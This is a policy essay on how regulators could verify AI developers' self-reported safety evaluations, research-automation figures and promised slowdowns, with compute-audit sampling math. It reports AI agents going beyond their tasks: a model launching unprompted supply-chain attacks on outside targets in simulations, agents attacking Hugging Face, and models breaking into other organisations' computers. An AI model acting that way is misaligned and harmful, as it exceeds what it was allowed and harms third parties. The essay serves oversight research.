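Many proposed AI rules take the form "if a model crosses this threshold, the developer must do that". IFP, an American think tank, wants to govern automated AI research this way. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or new applications. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will help people compromise when they disagree about how fast AI will advance. But those people also have to trust the measurement, which the developer usually makes at present. The developer is therefore offering reassurance about its own work if it reports a result below the threshold, and admitting that the rule applies to it if it reports one above.

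In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A reader can reasonably believe the first statement without a check. The second depends on the line between significant help and replacing a rare expert, and Anthropic both set that line and decided that the model fell below it. Customers couldn't have contradicted this finding, because they get the model with its safeguards on. A government laboratory or a specialist such as SecureBio could have, if it had been given the model without safeguards and more than a few days to test it.

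Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, then said in a filing for investors a day later that it had. Both statements can be accurate because the filing counted expected progress, but an authority that received only the system card would have recorded a "no". METR was well placed to disagree because it had worked inside the company.

Outsiders without that access had to rely on benchmarks. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that AI abilities have grown faster since its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch AI's result doesn't refute Anthropic's, because benchmarks measure the finished models that outsiders can reach, and faster research inside a company may take months to show up in those models.

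Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is even harder to contradict. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. A model could overrate or underrate its own contribution, and a reader can't tell which without human ratings of the same tasks. The company's motives don't settle the question either, because a high figure might impress investors but also worry regulators. Anthropic's employees could have contradicted the figure, because they know who led their projects. An outside checker would need access to a random sample of the tasks, and people to rate them again.

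OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. This admission put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because the company limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. If OpenAI had rated Astra only High, ordinary customers could not have proved the rating wrong, because the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

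Britain's AI Security Institute was in a better position because OpenAI had let it test Astra before release with the cybersecurity filters off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out an unprompted supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. That result fits OpenAI's label, but the institute published it on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

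An authority can adapt its rules to this imbalance by acting at once when a developer reports being above a threshold, and using its few checks on developers that report being below one, starting with those closest to it. It can also apply the stricter duties unless the developer can rule out the danger, as OpenAI did voluntarily when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The developer would still judge whether it had ruled out the danger, but it would have to produce evidence that somebody could examine later.

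However, if the consequences of admissions are too harsh, developers will stop making them. In the example, the two honest developers would then also report "safe", and the authority would learn nothing from the 100 identical reports.

Admissions of danger can also become unreliable when they slow down competitors. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that developers pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, so that the company that reports the danger doesn't fall behind. But a company that is already behind might welcome a pause and have a reason to exaggerate what it found. Someone would therefore have to check reports of danger as well as reports of safety.

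### Checking a promise to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow the growth of AI abilities so that safety work can keep up, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any slowdown. Once they were in place, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and then governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

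A company that slows down alone may lose customers and its technical lead, while one that slows down with its rivals loses much less. Before slowing down, a company therefore needs to believe every rival's promise to do the same. If it has three rivals who decide independently, and it is 82% confident in each, the chance that all three are keeping their promises is only about 55%. At 94% confidence in each, the chance rises to about 83%.

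What the companies would have to check depends on what they promised:

| Promise | How a company could secretly break it | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Start no large training run without approval | Train in an undeclared data centre, or record the run as something else | A complete list of data centres and an account of what their chips did |
| Limit the computing power used to make AI more capable | Label such research as safety work, or have an outside company do it | Logs of each task, descriptions of a random sample of projects, and suppliers' records |
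| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Let staff reach it through the customer service, or use a rival's new model | Records of who used which model, with internal and customer use kept apart |

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all such promises require checks on computing use, because a company can break almost any of them on machines nobody is watching. Auditors would have to confirm that the machines they can see are doing what the company reports, and that there are no others.

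Lifland also warns against limiting only training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay and the company could apply them all at once when training resumed. Capabilities might then jump suddenly, even if the training records had shown full compliance with the slowdown.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what companies could publish, for example every two weeks. In its example of a slowdown, research that makes AI more capable falls from about two-thirds of a company's computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. The company would also describe 30 projects from outside that kind of research, which the auditor would pick at random in proportion to their computing use. If a tenth of the computing power reported as outside that research went to mislabelled projects, the sample would have a 96% chance of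 including at least one of them.

Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project. Dean and Larsen admit that the line between the two kinds of research is hard to define, and they think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with extra measures the error could be about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, one with 500,000 H100 chips could hide enough in a month to train three models at the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The checks might confirm that most of the industry had shifted its resources, but they could not rule out one secret project.

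Karpf mainly objects that Amodei's evaluators lack government backing. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and banks that misbehave face large fines. Without that backing, Karpf expects the evaluators to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. This problem matters to rivals as much as to the public, because OpenAI can't plan around an evaluator's report on Anthropic if Anthropic can end the evaluator's access the following week.

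Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access since mid-October. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a new model before using its results to improve future ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that some safety experts still consider his plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

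The METR researchers could check the 14-day wait if their access includes records of how staff use new models. Anthropic's other promise, to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, is harder to verify because an evaluator who can see when training starts must also know when it would otherwise have started. A checking body could help by asking every developer to file its training schedule now and keeping the dated copies confidential.

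A public body could also help companies coordinate legally. According to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, a Bulgarian news article about the September essay, Amodei acknowledged that competition law might obstruct some cooperation. Rivals that exchange their research plans could look like a cartel. If they sent the plans to the public body instead, it could tell each company only whether the others had kept to the agreement. A body without engineers could collect the filings and report whether companies had complied, but it would still need auditors to check the filings.

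Verification is harder still between countries. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares two approaches. Inspectors could confirm that chips run only permitted models, which would support a complete training halt, or that training stays within agreed limits, which allows some work to continue but is arguably harder technically. Lui warns against relying mainly on the first. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, says the tools for either are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

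Amodei considers a broad international pause unlikely, partly for this reason. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his view that democracies need as large a lead as possible to have "breathing room". A lead makes imperfect verification more tolerable because a rival that cheats would take longer to catch up, but it also gives the country behind less reason to agree. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, and that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

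### What an unverified report can support

An authority can put an unchecked report to good use in decisions that don't require the report to be true:

- It can hold the company to a public promise. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework only because OpenAI had published one.
- It can keep the report as evidence for a later lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI depends heavily on what the company had said about its safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that merely complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* under the username thezvi, agrees but doubts that liability can do the job alone.
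- It can draw up questions for an inspector. If a company publishes a test score, it should have transcripts, a grading program and a record of earlier runs, and the inspector can ask for each by name.
- It can learn about new risks early. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Two companies with little to gain from saying so are good evidence that the problem is not peculiar to one of them.

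An unverified report that an AI system is safe is a poor basis for approving a release, excusing a developer from a test, relaxing a safeguard or telling the public not to worry. In each case, if the report understates the risk, the developer benefits and other people bear the harm.

An authority might accept an unverified report for a limited trial with a few customers, provided it can stop the trial, and insist on a check before the developer publishes the model's weights. A developer can withdraw a model from its API within hours of discovering a false claim, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

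### Whether to require reports first

Supporters of laws like California's SB 53 argue that governments don't yet know enough to write good detailed rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that generate evidence, partly because AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science and partly because early choices are hard to undo. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to report is a way for governments to start learning before they settle the other rules.

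The same argument applies to verification, because a legislature that made today's tests compulsory might be stuck with bad ones. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation and helped write the 2025 California report, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex, and she called tests that involve several agents "a mess."

The opposing view is that disclosure without verification gives false comfort. Readers may treat a report that deserves 82% confidence as if it settled the matter, and politicians can point to a law that produces many reports. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. IFP supports more disclosure but says open letters and the companies' private studies are not enough to properly evaluate the companies' claims about automated research. It wants Congress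 to give CAISI, the American testing centre, at least $84 million a year, more than eight times what Congress set aside in 2024. Anthropic writes such reports itself, yet its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator to what California and New York already require.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation, while most critics would keep the reports. The main disagreement is over how much developers may do while the evidence accumulates. Waiting is easier to defend if the likely mistakes are small and reversible, and much harder if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months.

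The case for reporting first also has a statistical weakness. Suppose there are 100 models, and developers report "safe" for all the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. If 80 models are safe, the authority gets 98 reassuring reports. If only 50 are safe, it gets 95. The second case has 2.5 times as many unsafe models, but an official counting reports would hardly notice the difference. Collecting reports for several more years wouldn't help much, because the same developers would keep making the same claims. The reports would still contain useful details about methods and incidents, but they would be poor evidence of how safe the industry was overall.

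If auditors thoroughly checked ten of the reassuring reports, chosen at random, and caught every false one, they would expect to find about two in the safer industry and five in the more dangerous one. Ten checks can't measure the share of false reports precisely, but auditors would learn far more from them than from the count of reports. The choice has to be random because if officials pick the reports that look most suspicious, they may catch more false ones, but they won't learn how far to trust the rest.
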